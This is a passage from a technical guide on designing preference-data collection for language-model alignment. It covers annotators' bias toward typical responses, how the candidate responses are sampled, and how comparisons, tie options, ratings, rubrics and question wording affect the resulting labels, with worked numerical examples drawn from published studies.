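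None of this measured typicality bias, since both traditional and secular values can be expressed in predictable or eccentric prose. But in the survey, people in the United States chose the default response 61% of the time, when random choice would give 25%. The figures were 53% in Italy, 51% in France, 45% in Brazil and 35% in India. Typicality bias may have contributed, because a model's default response is probably the most typical of the four.

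A preference for typical responses is unlikely to fully explain the default response's 61% share. If the other three responses split the remaining 39% equally, each would have 13%, and the default would be 4.7 times as popular as each of them. With an α of 0.57, the HelpSteer estimate, that would require a gap of about 2.7 nats per token, more than four times the standard deviation of the gaps in the HelpSteer matched pairs. The default response may have been better, or it may have avoided an emphasis on values that nobody had asked for. Someone could test this by scoring the typicality of all four responses and running the matched regression with a separate measure of quality. The same analysis would work on the dataset's first turns.

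### Does more varied data change what a model learns?

Zhang, Milli and colleagues also ran a training experiment with prompts from PRISM, a dataset of conversations in which 1,500 people discussed values and other topics with chatbots. They built three versions of the data, which differed only in the candidate responses:

1. Llama 3.3 70B generated the candidates independently.
2. The candidates were PRISM's original ones, which came from 21 models. These were an older group than the 21 in the survey.
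3. Llama 3.3 70B generated the candidates with negatively-correlated sampling.

In each version, a GPT-4o judge picked the response that best expressed a chosen value. The researchers trained models on these choices, then had the same judge compare each trained model's responses with the original's. A win rate near 50% means training had little effect. The table gives the results for Llama 3.3 70B after supervised fine-tuning and DPO.

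| Value to learn | One model, independent | 21 models, independent | One model, negatively correlated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secular-rational | 51% | 52% | 64% |
| Traditional | 50% | 53% | 82% |
| Self-expression | 59% | 62% | 87% |
| Survival | 58% | 60% | 85% |

Negatively-correlated sampling, which prompts a single model, gave a higher win rate than data from 21 models without that prompt in 31 of 32 comparisons across four training methods, two model sizes and four values. The exception was an 8-billion-parameter model that was given examples of survival values in its prompt but no further training.

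The DPO results are the fairest test. In the reinforcement learning runs, the researchers often needed a larger β for the independently sampled data, because models trained with a smaller one collapsed into refusing or answering "no" to almost everything. Some of the difference in those runs may therefore come from β rather than the candidates.

The experiment shows that a consistent preference is easier to learn when the candidates differ in the relevant way. Because no person judged the candidates, it leaves open whether people give less biased judgments when they see such candidates. The automated judge applied one stated value and had no reason to favour familiar phrasing. Zhang, Milli and colleagues consider their evidence for the new method weaker than their evidence against the old one, since they tested only two scales of values.

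### Selecting a diverse subset

An older method leaves the prompt alone and filters the responses afterwards. Jinnai and Honda (2024), in *Annotation-Efficient Preference Optimization for Language Model Alignment*, generated up to 128 responses to each prompt and selected two for annotation. Their method, AEPO, chooses the pair with the highest value of

s(A) + s(B) − λ u(A, B)

where u(A, B) is the similarity of the two responses, s is a response's average similarity to the whole pool, and λ sets the importance of diversity. The first two terms are meant to select for quality, on the theory that a good response resembles many others. The last term penalises pairs that are too alike.

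Jinnai and Honda trained a 7-billion-parameter model on the selected pairs and used a scoring model to compare it with the version before preference training. The trained model won 57% to 58% of the time with random pairs, 55% with λ at 0, where only the quality terms counted, and 60% with λ at 1. A second scoring model found a smaller gain, from 56% to 57%. AEPO also did well on Anthropic's harmlessness data, but on the helpfulness data, annotating eight responses each for a quarter as many prompts worked better.

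These results are mainly of historical interest. Reward models supplied both the labels and the final scores, so the experiment contains no human typicality bias to reduce. The quality terms also give higher scores to responses that share what most of the pool has in common. For a request for a coffee joke, they would score the police-report joke highly because the model generates it so often. A designer who wants less typical candidates could still select from a large pool but would need a different measure of quality.

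### Variety can give the bias more to act on

A given α affects annotators' choices more when the typicality gap between responses is wider. With the HelpSteer α of 0.57 from Zhang, Yu and colleagues, annotators would pick the more typical of two equally good responses 53% of the time if the gap were 0.2 nats per token, and 64% of the time if it were 1.0.

The last column below extends the calculation to four equally good candidates, one of which is more typical than the others by the stated gap. It assumes that people choose among four candidates the same way they choose between two.

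| Gap (nats per token) | Typical response wins, two candidates | Typical response wins, four candidates |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 25% |
| 0.2 | 53% | 27% |
| 0.6 | 58% | 32% |
| 1.0 | 64% | 37% |

Suppose a designer replaces two stock coffee jokes, 0.2 nats apart, with a stock joke and an odd one, 1.0 nats apart. Annotators now have a real alternative, and some will prefer it. But if the jokes in each pair are equally good, the more typical joke's lead grows from 6 percentage points to 28. The annotators are no more biased than before, but typicality decides more of their choices because the jokes differ more in how typical they are.

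It is not known whether negatively-correlated sampling widens the typicality gaps between candidates in practice. It plausibly would when one candidate is a default response and the rest come from a prompt asking for diverse responses, as in the first turns of Community Alignment. When one prompt produces all the candidates, they may share a style and have similar typicality scores even though their content differs. Before paying annotators, a designer can test this by generating a few hundred sets of candidates with and without negatively-correlated sampling and comparing the spread of typicality scores.

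### Matching candidates on typicality

One response to the problem is to vary the content while holding typicality roughly constant. This is an inference from the choice model, and no published study appears to have tested it. The procedure could look like this:

1. Generate a large pool of responses to each prompt, using prompts that ask for variety.
2. Group the responses by their main idea, so that all the police-report jokes are together.
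3. Score each response's typicality under a base model, and note its length.
4. Pair responses from different groups whose scores differ by no more than, say, 0.2 nats per token and whose lengths are similar.
5. Include pairs from the unusual end of the pool as well as the typical end.

Close matches are easiest to find among ordinary responses, so without the last step the designer may discard the odd jokes and lose the variety that the first step produced. If four jokes score −1.4, −1.5, −2.3 and −2.4, pairing the first two and the last two keeps all four in the dataset, and the scores in each pair differ by only 0.1. At that gap, the more typical joke would win about 51% of the time.

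Matching reduces the number of choices that typicality decides, but it doesn't reduce α. A reward model could in principle still learn the same bias from enough closely matched pairs, though a realistic number would give it little information about typicality in either direction. If the gaps have a standard deviation of 0.1, even 7,000 pairs would leave a standard error of about 0.24 on α, by the approximate formula for independent pairs. The reward model's scores for typical and unusual responses would then depend partly on its starting point and on comparisons between other prompts.

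The opposite strategy is to keep the wide gaps in typicality, estimate α, and subtract the typicality term from the reward. This is also untested, and it requires separating typicality from quality, which is hard to do with existing preference data. If a designer chooses matching instead, it makes sense to set aside a random sample of unmatched pairs, because matched pairs can't be used to check whether the bias remains.

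### When a model supplies its own candidates

Developers often collect preferences in rounds: they train a model, use it to generate new candidates, and train again. Chen, He and colleagues (2026), in *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment*, analyse what this does to the model. They mainly study identity preference optimization (IPO), a relative of DPO with a solution that shows the role of the candidates explicitly. In the notation used here, it is

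π(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x) × exp(w(y)/β)

where w(y) is the average chance that response y beats an opponent drawn from the candidate pool. Changing the pool changes the opponents, and so changes the trained model even if people's preferences stay the same. This is not true of every method. If the Bradley–Terry model describes people's choices exactly and data are unlimited, some training objectives reach the same result from any pool that includes every response.

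Suppose joke A beats joke B 60% of the time, and a dull joke C loses to A 95% of the time and to B 93% of the time. If 80% of the pool is C and the rest is split equally between A and B, the average win rates of A and B differ by only 0.036, because both jokes mostly face C. If C makes up only 10% of the pool, the difference is 0.092. With β at 0.05, training multiplies the ratio of A's probability to B's by about 2 in the first case and about 6 in the second. Chen, He and colleagues prove more generally that when preferences have a consistent ranking, under certain conditions, shifting the pool towards higher-ranked responses makes the trained model concentrate more on the best of them. A better model supplies a better pool, so the effect can grow over repeated rounds of training.

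Over many rounds, the outcome depends on how much of the pool comes from the current model, how small β is, and whether the developer also resets π_ref to the latest model. If the developer resets π_ref completely each round and the ranking is consistent, the model ends up giving only the top-ranked response. If π_ref stays partly tied to a fixed model, the collapse is incomplete, but it worsens as β falls or as more candidates come from the current model. Making the fixed source more diverse does not prevent the collapse. When preferences are circular, as in rock-paper-scissors, the model can swing between responses without settling.

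Chen, He and colleagues checked these predictions by turning HelpSteer ratings into preferences among four responses and applying the formula for 3,000 rounds. Stronger feedback drove diversity close to zero across 4,924 sets with a consistent ranking. The simulation used no new annotators and trained no language model, so it is better evidence for the mathematics than for what would happen in a real project.

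If several jokes are equally good and the typicality bias α is positive, annotators' choices rank them by typicality. Under complete resets, the theorem then implies that the model eventually tells only the most typical joke. A smaller α delays this outcome but doesn't prevent it. When collection runs for several rounds, a fixed π_ref and a steady share of candidates from outside the current model are therefore more useful than a single diverse batch at the start.

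## Choosing between comparisons, ratings and rubrics

Once the candidate responses are ready, a designer chooses how annotators will judge them. Depending on the format, the same two coffee jokes can produce a win for one joke, a tie or two identical ratings, and a reward model learns something different from each result.

### What annotators do in each format

Preference collections mostly use these formats:

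- Forced choice. The annotator reads two responses and picks one, however small the difference.
- Comparison with a tie option. The annotator can also answer that the two are equally good.
- Graded comparison. The annotator says how much better one response is, such as "much" or "slightly", often with "similar" in the middle.
- Rating. The annotator scores one response at a time, usually from 1 to 5 or 1 to 7.
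- Rubric. The annotator checks one response against a list of criteria, each worth some points, and the points add up to a score.

An annotator who rates jokes needs a personal standard for what a 4 is and has to apply it consistently all session. Comparing two jokes is easier because it doesn't require such a standard, but a plain comparison records only which joke the annotator preferred, not by how much. A rubric records why a response got its score. However, a response gets no credit for qualities the rubric's writer didn't anticipate, and it is hard to list in advance what makes a joke funny.

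### What a tie option changes

Suppose 100 annotators compare two equally good coffee jokes, one more typical than the other. Twenty prefer the typical joke, twenty prefer the other, and sixty have no preference. In a forced choice, the sixty still have to pick. If 65% of them pick the typical joke, it gains 39 votes and the other joke gains 21, so the final count is 59 to 41. If there is a tie option and all sixty use it, the count is 20 to 20.

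The middle row of this table shows what happens if only forty of the sixty use the tie option and the other twenty still split 65 to 35.

| Format | Typical joke | Tie | Other joke | Typical joke's share without ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forced choice | 59 | not offered | 41 | 59% |
| Tie option, forty use it | 33 | 40 | 27 | 55% |
| Tie option, all sixty use it | 20 | 60 | 20 | 50% |

A reward model that fitted the 59 to 41 split exactly would put the jokes' scores 0.36 apart. With β at 0.1, training would multiply the ratio of their probabilities by about 38. The factor is about 7 for the middle row and 1 for the bottom row.

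These numbers are illustrative. The studies discussed below did not vary the tie option with human annotators, so we can't tell from them how many indifferent people would use it. If typical text feels better because it is easier to read, some annotators will sincerely report a preference even when they can choose "tie". Others may choose "tie" to avoid the effort of looking for a real difference. A designer can check for this by including some pairs with an obvious winner.

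The Bradley–Terry model has no tie outcome, so some developers discard the ties they collect. Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023) did this in *Peering Through Preferences* before training a reward model on comparisons. Discarding ties can exaggerate a preference. Suppose 30 annotators prefer the typical joke, 10 prefer the other and 60 call a tie. Without the ties, the typical joke has 75% of the votes. If each tie counts as half a vote for each joke, it has 60%. With β at 0.1 and an exact fit, a 75% share would multiply the ratio of the two jokes' probabilities by about 59,000, while a 60% share would multiply it by about 58. A real reward model learns from many pairs and wouldn't fit one so closely, but the error would be in the same direction. A tie option is therefore much more useful if the ties stay in the dataset.

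The argument for forced choice is that every judgment produces a winner. In *JudgmentBench*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave lawyers no tie option because they wanted the most information from every vote, and told them to go with a slight preference even if it felt like a coin toss. This is reasonable for measuring quality, since random choices cancel out over many judgments, but a lean towards typical phrasing does not.

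A graded comparison is a compromise that lets the sixty indifferent annotators answer "slightly better", so the designer can give their answers less weight. If a slight preference counts for half, the typical joke's share in the example falls from 59% to 56%. The designer can also use the grades to check whether the lean towards typical responses is concentrated among the slight preferences, as it should be if annotators mostly use typicality to break ties.

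### Ratings and comparisons often disagree

Bansal and colleagues tested whether people's ratings predict their comparisons. Alpaca-7B, an early open chat model, wrote five short responses to each instruction. Annotators rated responses from 1 to 7 and, separately, compared pairs of them with "equal" as an option. The researchers converted the ratings into preferences, counting equal ratings as ties. These preferences disagreed with the direct comparisons on 58% of 500 pairs. When GPT-3.5-Turbo did the same tasks, the disagreement rate was 59% on about 42,000 pairs.

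Ties probably account for some of the 58%, because a tie in one format and a preference in the other counted as a full disagreement, and annotators gave so many responses the top rating that ties were likely. Some disagreement would be expected anyway, since people disagree with each other even within a single format. When Bansal and colleagues checked one person's comparisons against the majority of three others, agreement was only 63%, even with half credit when just one side answered "equal".

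However, the disagreements tended to involve responses that annotators saw as close in quality, where typicality can most easily decide the outcome. Some disagreements also seemed to have a pattern. In the examples the researchers examined, annotators gave higher ratings to responses that packed in more information, but favoured accuracy when comparing two responses.

The format also affected which model seemed better. Bansal and colleagues trained one reward model on ratings and another on comparisons, with GPT-3.5-Turbo supplying both kinds of feedback. They used each reward model to select the best of several Alpaca responses, then had people judge the selected responses against those of a reference model. This table shows how much each reward model raised Alpaca's win rate, in percentage points.

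| How people judged the results | Reward model trained on comparisons | Reward model trained on ratings |
|---|---|---|
| By comparison | 11.2 | 5.3 |
| By rating | 4 | 5 |

The first reward model looks twice as good as the second in comparisons but slightly worse in ratings. A team that collects preferences and evaluates the finished model in the same format may therefore overestimate its improvement. These are 2023 results from a weak model, and better models may produce a different pattern.

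### Irrelevant features sway comparisons more than ratings

The format can also affect how easily a judge is distracted. Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, using four open language models as judges. The models were from the Llama and Qwen families and had between 3 billion and 72 billion parameters.

One experiment used pairs of responses from MT-Bench, a set of open-ended conversations. After each judge chose between the two responses, another model rewrote the losing one to be more assertive, wordier or more flattering. The judges' preference flipped in about 35% of cases when they compared the pair again, but the order flipped in only about 9% when they rated each response separately. The three kinds of rewriting had almost the same effect.

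In another experiment, both responses in each pair followed every formatting instruction in the prompt, but one also had a distracting feature. The researchers told the judges to assess only the formatting, so the correct answer was always a tie. Judges who rated the responses gave both the same score 85% to 93% of the time, but those who compared them called a tie only 2% to 7% of the time, even though their prompt offered that option. If people behave the same way, offering a tie option will do little to keep such features from swaying comparisons.

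A low flip rate does not prove that ratings are less biased, because a coarse scale can hide a small effect. Suppose stock phrasing raises every annotator's impression of a joke by 0.2 points, and annotators round to the nearest whole number. About 80% will give the joke the same rating they would have given it anyway. The other 20% will rate it one point higher, so the joke's average rating still rises by 0.2. A reward model trained on thousands of these ratings can therefore learn the bias.

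Tripathi and colleagues did not test typicality, and a more assertive response may be more or less predictable than the original. MT-Bench also has no independent measure of quality, so some of the rewritten responses may have deserved to win. The formatting experiment avoids that problem because the researchers automatically checked that responses followed the instructions.

### Lawyers' comparisons recover more of the intended order than rubrics

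Yang and colleagues tested people and reached an apparently opposite conclusion. They had 51 practising lawyers judge responses to 30 legal tasks, such as summarising a contract or drafting counterarguments to a brief. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the responses at three intended levels of quality (excellent, good and intermediate). The researchers set the level by prompting for more or less depth, precision, completeness, clear reasoning, judgment and nuance.

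For each task, a lawyer judged three responses, one from each level. The format alternated from task to task. The lawyer either compared all three pairs or scored each response with a rubric that legal experts had written for the task.

| | Comparisons | Rubrics |
|---|---|---|
| Number of judgments | 1,530 | 1,539 |
| Rank correlation with the intended order | 0.908 | 0.150 |
| How often the higher-quality response won | 66.9% | 54.2% |
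| Median time per judgment | 1.92 minutes | 4.73 minutes |

Yang and colleagues calculated the correlations after pooling the lawyers' answers on each task, which makes the difference between formats look larger than it does in individual judgments. About 17 lawyers compared each pair of quality levels. If each lawyer independently picks the better response 67% of the time, the majority will be right about 93% of the time, compared with only about 64% if each picks it 54% of the time. Pooling likewise strengthens any preference for typical responses that annotators share.

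The rubrics did poorly because most of their criteria did not distinguish the responses. Responses from different levels got the same points on a single criterion about three-quarters of the time. The better response got more points in 13% to 14% of cases and fewer in 11% to 12%. Other rubrics might have done better, because these came from an existing benchmark and were not written to detect these differences.

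How much time comparisons save depends on the number of responses. For two responses, a designer needs either one comparison or two rubric scores, so by these medians the rubric takes about five times as long. For six responses, comparing all 15 pairs takes about as long as scoring each response once with the rubric.

### How much of the lawyers' preference was for length?

The better responses were nearly always the longer ones. A lawyer who simply picked the longer response would have matched the intended order in 99.3% of pairs. Yang and colleagues therefore ran a follow-up with 12 of the original lawyers:

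1. They took pairs that a lawyer had already judged and kept the excellent response unchanged.
2. They had the model rewrite the weaker response so that it was now longer than the excellent one, by about as many words as it had previously been shorter.
3. The same lawyer compared the new pair, with the responses in random order.

Over 300 comparisons, the excellent response's win rate fell from 70.3% to 43.7%. To interpret this, the researchers assumed that length helps a response when it is longer exactly as much as it hurts when it is shorter. If L is the effect of length and Q is the effect of everything else, in percentage points, then

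50 + Q + L = 70.3 and 50 + Q − L = 43.7

Solving these gives an L of 13.3 and a Q of 7.0, so length accounts for about two-thirds of the excellent responses' original advantage. Under the model, if both responses had the same length, the excellent one would win 57% of the time (95% confidence interval roughly 51% to 63%).

That is close to the 54.2% for rubrics, but the two figures are not directly comparable. The follow-up left out comparisons between good and intermediate responses. It also did not include rubrics, so the rubric result may depend on length too. A preference for length is not always a bias, since a longer legal analysis may cover more of the issues, and rewriting the weaker response to be longer may have improved it. Even so, the follow-up weakens the case that comparisons are much better at detecting quality.

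### Why the two studies seem to conflict

The type of judge can't fully explain the difference between the two studies' results. Tripathi and colleagues tested models and Yang and colleagues tested people, but Yang and colleagues also gave the legal tasks to eight model judges, and all eight recovered the intended order better with comparisons. Claude Opus 4.8 favoured the higher-quality response 89% of the time when comparing and about 47% when using the rubrics. For GPT-5.4 the figures were 60% and 43%.

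A better explanation is that the studies measured different things. Tripathi and colleagues added irrelevant features and counted how often the judgment changed. Yang and colleagues varied quality and counted how often the judgment followed it. Seeing two responses side by side makes any difference between them easier to notice, relevant or not. Comparisons could therefore do well on the legal tasks and badly in the distraction experiments.

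In the regression for measuring typicality bias, this would mean that comparing responses raises both α, the weight on typicality, and b, the weight on quality. A designer needs to know which rises more, but neither study shows this, because neither measured the effects of both quality and an irrelevant feature in both formats.

The alternatives to comparison also differed. Tripathi and colleagues' judges gave each response a single score, while the lawyers worked through a list of criteria, so neither the stability of the ratings nor the poor results of the rubrics is evidence about the other method.

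### What Infinity-Chat can and can't show

Of these studies, the one with the most useful data on typicality is *Artificial Hivemind*, in which Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) measured how alike models' responses are. They also collected human judgments in two formats on 50 open-ended prompts from their Infinity-Chat dataset:

- For the ratings, people scored 15 responses to each prompt from 1 to 5. With 25 annotators per response, this produced 18,750 ratings.
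- For the comparisons, people judged 10 pairs of responses to each prompt on a five-option scale with "similar" in the middle. With 25 annotators per pair, this produced 12,500 judgments.

The researchers grouped the responses to each prompt into 15 clusters and sampled one from each, which made the candidates more varied than independent samples. The question differed slightly between formats. Raters judged how well a response achieved the user's goal, while people making comparisons said which response was better.

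Jiang and colleagues then used perplexity, which is lower for more predictable text, to measure how predictable each response was under 56 language models. They correlated predictability with the average human judgment. The table gives the rank correlations, with the chat version of Llama 3.1 70B as an example.

| | Ratings | Comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Range across 56 models | 0.32 to 0.40 | 0.31 to 0.46 |
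| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.37 | 0.43 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, narrowest "similar quality" subset | 0.27 | 0.26 |

People preferred more predictable responses in both formats, and for nearly all the models the correlation was somewhat higher for comparisons. This fits the typicality-bias hypothesis, but it isn't an estimate of α.

The main problem, as in the four-dataset check, is that nothing controls for quality, and the responses came from more than 70 models. Measuring predictability with chat models rather than base models adds to the problem. Chat models have often been trained on human preferences, so they may assign a response high probability partly because people like that kind of response.

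Restricting the data to responses of similar quality, as in the last row of the table, does not clearly solve the problem, because Jiang and colleagues selected these subsets using the same human judgments they were trying to predict. For ratings, they removed responses with unusually high or low scores. For comparisons, they kept the 60% of pairs that annotators most often called similar. This leaves less variation in the judgments, which tends to lower a correlation whatever its cause.

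The two columns are not directly comparable either. The ratings column pools responses to all 50 prompts, so it partly reflects differences between prompts. Requests for a motto and for an essay, for example, may differ in how predictable the responses are and how generously people rate them. The comparisons column uses only differences between responses to the same prompt. This difference in method could explain the gap between 0.37 and 0.43 even if the format had no effect on annotators.

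None of the four studies in this section estimated α, so none can show whether it changes when people judge the same items in a different format. The HelpSteer estimate and the four-dataset check don't settle this either. The evidence shows that format changes people's answers, but not which format produces the least typicality bias.

### How to compare formats directly

Someone could get a first estimate from Infinity-Chat without collecting many new judgments. The regression for comparing two protocols would work here, with the two formats as the protocols and new annotators to assess quality. The steps specific to this dataset are:

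1. Keep the comparison pairs in which people also rated both responses.
2. For each pair, calculate the more typical response's share of the votes in the comparisons, counting each tie as half a vote for each response.
3. Do the same with the ratings: pair each rating of one response with each rating of the other, let the higher one win, and split the ties.

With only 50 prompts, this would probably detect only a large difference. A new pilot could use more prompts and randomly assign annotators to forced choice, graded comparison with a "similar" option, or rating. Splitting the ties puts all three on the same scale. Discarding ties instead would leave the formats that allow them with mostly clear preferences. Both α and b may then look larger even if annotators are no more biased, so the designer should compare the ratio of α to b across formats.

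Ties can also increase the number of matched pairs a study needs. The estimate of 7,100 per arm applies only if every pair has a winner. If 60% of judgments are ties and the analysis discards them, the designer would need about 17,750 per arm.

A designer who can't run a pilot could reasonably use graded comparisons with a "similar" option, keep every answer, and pair responses of similar length, though the evidence for this is indirect. In the legal study, comparisons were faster and better at recovering quality differences. The "similar" option means that annotators with no preference don't have to pick the response that reads more easily. If the task has checkable requirements, such as whether a summary contains the right dates, a short rubric can cover those and the comparison can cover everything else.

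## Writing the question and the rater guidelines

A designer could ask an annotator which of two coffee jokes is better, which is more original, or which they would tell at work. The same annotator might choose the police-report joke for the first and third questions but the other joke for the second. The question and the guidelines therefore influence whether annotators treat familiarity as a merit, a fault or neither.

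### One overall judgment

The simplest approach is to ask annotators which response they prefer. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), a study of chatbots' use of stored memories, asked participants which of two chatbot answers they would prefer to receive. Its instructions deliberately did not present more personalisation as desirable. Similarly neutral instructions suit a designer who wants to find out whether people like unusual responses. The drawback is that annotators then rely on their own idea of quality, including any preference for the familiar.

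Detailed guidelines can add to that lean without ever mentioning familiarity. Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *HelpSteer3-Preference*, published the guidelines for a dataset of more than 40,000 comparisons. Annotators scored each response for correctness, coherence, complexity of language, length and overall helpfulness, then said which response was better and by how much. None of the five scales covers originality, and several instructions could count against an unusual but good response:

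- Answers that are easier to understand "should generally be preferred". Stock phrasing is easy to read, so this favours it in a close call.
- Annotators tick boxes for "awkward phrasing" and "style changes". The guidelines object only to unwarranted changes of style, but the annotator has to decide whether a story's sudden shift of voice was warranted.
- If two responses tie on everything more important, annotators may decide by length or by complexity of language. The guidelines do not suggest deciding by originality.

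Annotators can still reward originality, because the helpfulness score includes "any other relevant quality consideration". But the guidelines mention readability and not originality, so annotators have to think of originality themselves. Emphasizing readability is reasonable for the science and coding tasks that make up a third of the dataset, but riskier if a designer copies the guidelines for a dataset of jokes or stories.

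### Making originality part of the score

A rubric can instead define originality as part of quality. In *Beyond Correctness* (Ying, Li, Qu and colleagues, 2025), 11 trained annotators scored creative writing from 0 to 3. A 3 is for original work fit for publication, and a 2 for competent work that is "predictable and lacking in originality". Under this rubric, the cold-brew joke could get a 3 if it works, but the police-report joke would get at most a 2, however well told.

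This may replace a bias toward typical responses with a bias against them. The general rubric gives a competent product manual as an example of a 2, though most readers want a manual to be predictable. The annotators also had separate standards for each genre, which may have reduced the problem.

Ordinary reward models picked the higher-scoring response in the resulting pairs only 52.7% of the time on average. One would expect this if their training data rarely rewarded originality, but the result doesn't establish the cause. The results seem to contain a copying error, since two of the four models have identical English scores in seven of eight genres. Without those scores, the average would be about 55%.

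### Scoring originality separately

If raters score originality separately, a developer can decide after collecting the ratings how much it should count. The choice of scales matters because people's preference between two texts can depend on the quality they are judging. In *What Are LLMs Doing to Scientific Communication?* (2026), raters compared people's scientific writing with versions that a language model had tried to improve. They favoured the model's versions most for clarity and excitement, and only slightly for authenticity.

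Separate scales do not help if none of them measures originality. *From Feelings to Metrics* (2026) collected an overall preference and preferences on seven dimensions, which included clarity and tone but not originality.

Two studies do treat novelty as a separate label, though on a small scale or with a model's help:

- In *LLM generation novelty through the lens of semantic similarity* (2025), one person compared 149 pairs of correct answers and judged which was more novel or creative. These judgments matched an automatic measure of distance from the model's training text 83% of the time.
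- *Death of the Novel(ty)* (2025) separates novelty from "pragmaticality", which is roughly whether an expression makes sense in its context. A language model scored the texts, and each extra unit of novelty multiplied the odds that experts preferred a text by 1.88. The pragmaticality scores did not predict the experts' choices, which the researchers put down to the model being worse at judging it.

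The second result is evidence against a simple preference for the familiar. It doesn't rule out typicality bias, because a text can express a new idea in predictable words, and the analysis did not match the texts on overall quality.

In principle, a developer could use originality scores to offset annotators' bias toward typical responses. Suppose typicality has a weight of α = 0.57 in annotators' choices, and originality scores fall by 1.5 points for each extra nat per token of typicality. Adding 0.38 times the originality score to the reward would cancel the typicality term, because 0.38 × 1.5 = 0.57. This method is untested, and it would fail if annotators gave every joke they liked a high originality score.

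### Telling annotators to ignore familiarity

Guidelines can address the bias more directly by telling annotators not to favor typical responses. *Prototypicality Bias Reveals Blindspots in Multimodal Evaluation Metrics* (Roy, Bhatia and Eger, 2026) used such an instruction for images. In one example, the requested scene is an animal beside a pond, with a single small branch behind it. One image shows a cockroach and one branch. The other shows a cat, the more typical animal, but depicts the branch incorrectly.

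Six annotators judged 900 pairs like this. Their instructions were to consider only how well each image matched the prompt, and not to prefer one for being "more common, realistic, aesthetically pleasing, or prototypical". The majority chose the correct image in 91% of the animal pairs, 86% of the pairs showing people and 82% of the object pairs.

The study had no group without the instruction, so it does not show that the instruction works. People might have done just as well without it, since they could check the answer by looking at the branches. The less typical image was also always the correct one, so an annotator who overcorrected and always chose it would have had a perfect score.

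GPT-5 received a similar instruction and put the correct image first only 51% to 56% of the time. These rates can't be fairly compared with people's, because GPT-5 rated each image separately on a four-point scale and the researchers counted ties as failures.

For jokes, an instruction that covers both directions would be safer: "Do not prefer a joke because it is familiar or because it is unusual." It is unknown whether annotators can follow this, because they may not notice that familiarity has influenced them.

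### What happens when only the question changes

*Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) tested different questions on identical items. Participants learned a simple delivery game and then compared pairs of routes. The researchers randomly assigned nine people to each of three questions:

- "Which path do you prefer?"
- "Which path has better immediate outcomes?"
- "Which path reflects better decision-making?"

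The second question moved choices slightly towards the criterion it describes, and the change was statistically significant. The third had a smaller effect that could have been chance. In a follow-up with a less predictable game, the question "Which path do you prefer to start with?" significantly shifted choices towards a different criterion from the intended one.

Training had clearer effects. When the researchers explained a criterion, worked through an example and let people practise with feedback, choices moved significantly towards whichever of the two criteria was taught. In a new game, the effect held for only one criterion. Each group had only ten people, who judged routes rather than text, but the results suggest that guidelines should include worked examples as well as a carefully worded question. For jokes, the examples should include some where the stock joke is better and some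 where the unusual one is.

Telling people what their choices are for can also affect what they choose. *Instructing children to construct ideas into products alters children's creative idea selection* reports a randomised experiment in which primary school children held back from choosing original ideas when they expected to build them. By analogy, annotators might choose a safer shop name if asked which one they would put on their own shop.

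### When a judge misunderstands "creative"

Developers often use a language model in place of annotators, which makes it easy to test a question many times. Nik Khah and Bahreini did this with two families of small models, OLMo-2 and Zephyr. In each family, the base model and the model from each later training stage compared short stories from the other family.

When the question was which story was better, training barely changed the models' preference for predictable stories. By the best estimates, no trained model became even one percentage point more likely to pick the more predictable story. But with only ten story prompts, the data can't rule out an increase of about 5 points for pairs that differed widely in predictability.

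The researchers also checked the models' basic competence by pairing stories with copies whose words were in random order. The table shows how often each model preferred the intact story. The pass mark, set in advance, was 80%.

| Model | "More creative" | "Better" |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2 base | 95% | 100% |
| OLMo-2 after supervised fine-tuning | 47% | 97% |
| OLMo-2 after DPO | 47% | 98% |
| OLMo-2 final | 48% | 98% |
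| Zephyr base | 88% | 97% |
| Zephyr after supervised fine-tuning | 13% | 88% |
| Zephyr after DPO (final) | 40% | 98% |

Every trained model failed when asked which story was more creative. Most tended to pick whichever story came first. The fine-tuned Zephyr model chose the scrambled text 87% of the time, perhaps because it treated "creative" as "unusual".

The other question was accidentally worded "more better", but the two fine-tuned models also passed when the grammar was corrected. Despite passing this check, the models were not good judges in general. Even when asked which story was better, they chose a story that fitted the prompt over one written for a different prompt only 50% to 70% of the time.

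The study tested two families of 7-billion-parameter models, not people. Human annotators are unlikely to prefer scrambled text, but some may make a milder version of the same mistake by taking "creative" to mean unusual, while others take it to mean unusual and good. A designer should therefore define the word and check in a pilot that annotators apply the definition.

A pilot with a model judge should also try several phrasings of the question. In *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026), restructuring a question's clauses moved a model's annotations by 8 to 28 percentage points compared with other phrasings with the same intended meaning.

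### Why agreement is a poor sole target

Teams often revise guidelines to make annotators agree more. This makes sense for judgments of correctness, where higher agreement usually means fewer mistakes, as in HelpSteer2. For matters of taste, agreement can also rise because the guidelines give everyone the same bias.

Suppose two jokes are equally good and a proportion p of annotators choose the more typical one. Two randomly chosen annotators then agree with probability p² + (1 − p)².

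| Annotators choosing the typical joke | Chance that two annotators agree |
|---|---|
| 50% | 50% |
| 58% | 51% |
| 80% | 68% |
| 100% | 100% |

If guidelines told raters to pick the more familiar joke when in doubt, raters would agree perfectly on the pairs they were unsure about, but their bias toward familiar jokes would be as strong as possible. Removing that bias would bring agreement on those pairs back down to 50%.

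Filtering for agreement can hide the problem. For HelpSteer3, Wang and colleagues collected three to five judgments per pair, kept the three that agreed most, and dropped the pair if even those were far apart. Suppose two annotators rate a stock joke "better" than an odd one, a third rates it "slightly better", and two others strongly prefer the odd joke. The filter removes the two judgments favoring the odd joke, and the stock joke is labeled "better". The dataset's agreement score of 0.89, on a scale where 1 is perfect, partly reflects this filtering.

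An experiment on hate-speech labeling shows that changing the task can increase annotators' engagement and reduce their agreement. In *Activating the Annotator*, Munir, Mothilal and Ahmed (2026) had 104 people rate the harm of ambiguous posts on a five-point scale. Before rating, one group read a short scenario and discussed their own experience of the topic with a chatbot. The software turned the conversation into a first-person account that they could reread as they worked. The other group rated the posts without this preparation.

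The researchers measured the spread of ratings by entropy, which is 0 bits if everyone gives the same rating and 2.32 bits if people use all five ratings equally. Entropy averaged 2.05 bits in the group that discussed their experience and 1.88 bits in the other group. Agreement was lower in the first group (0.066 against 0.111), though both figures are close to chance.

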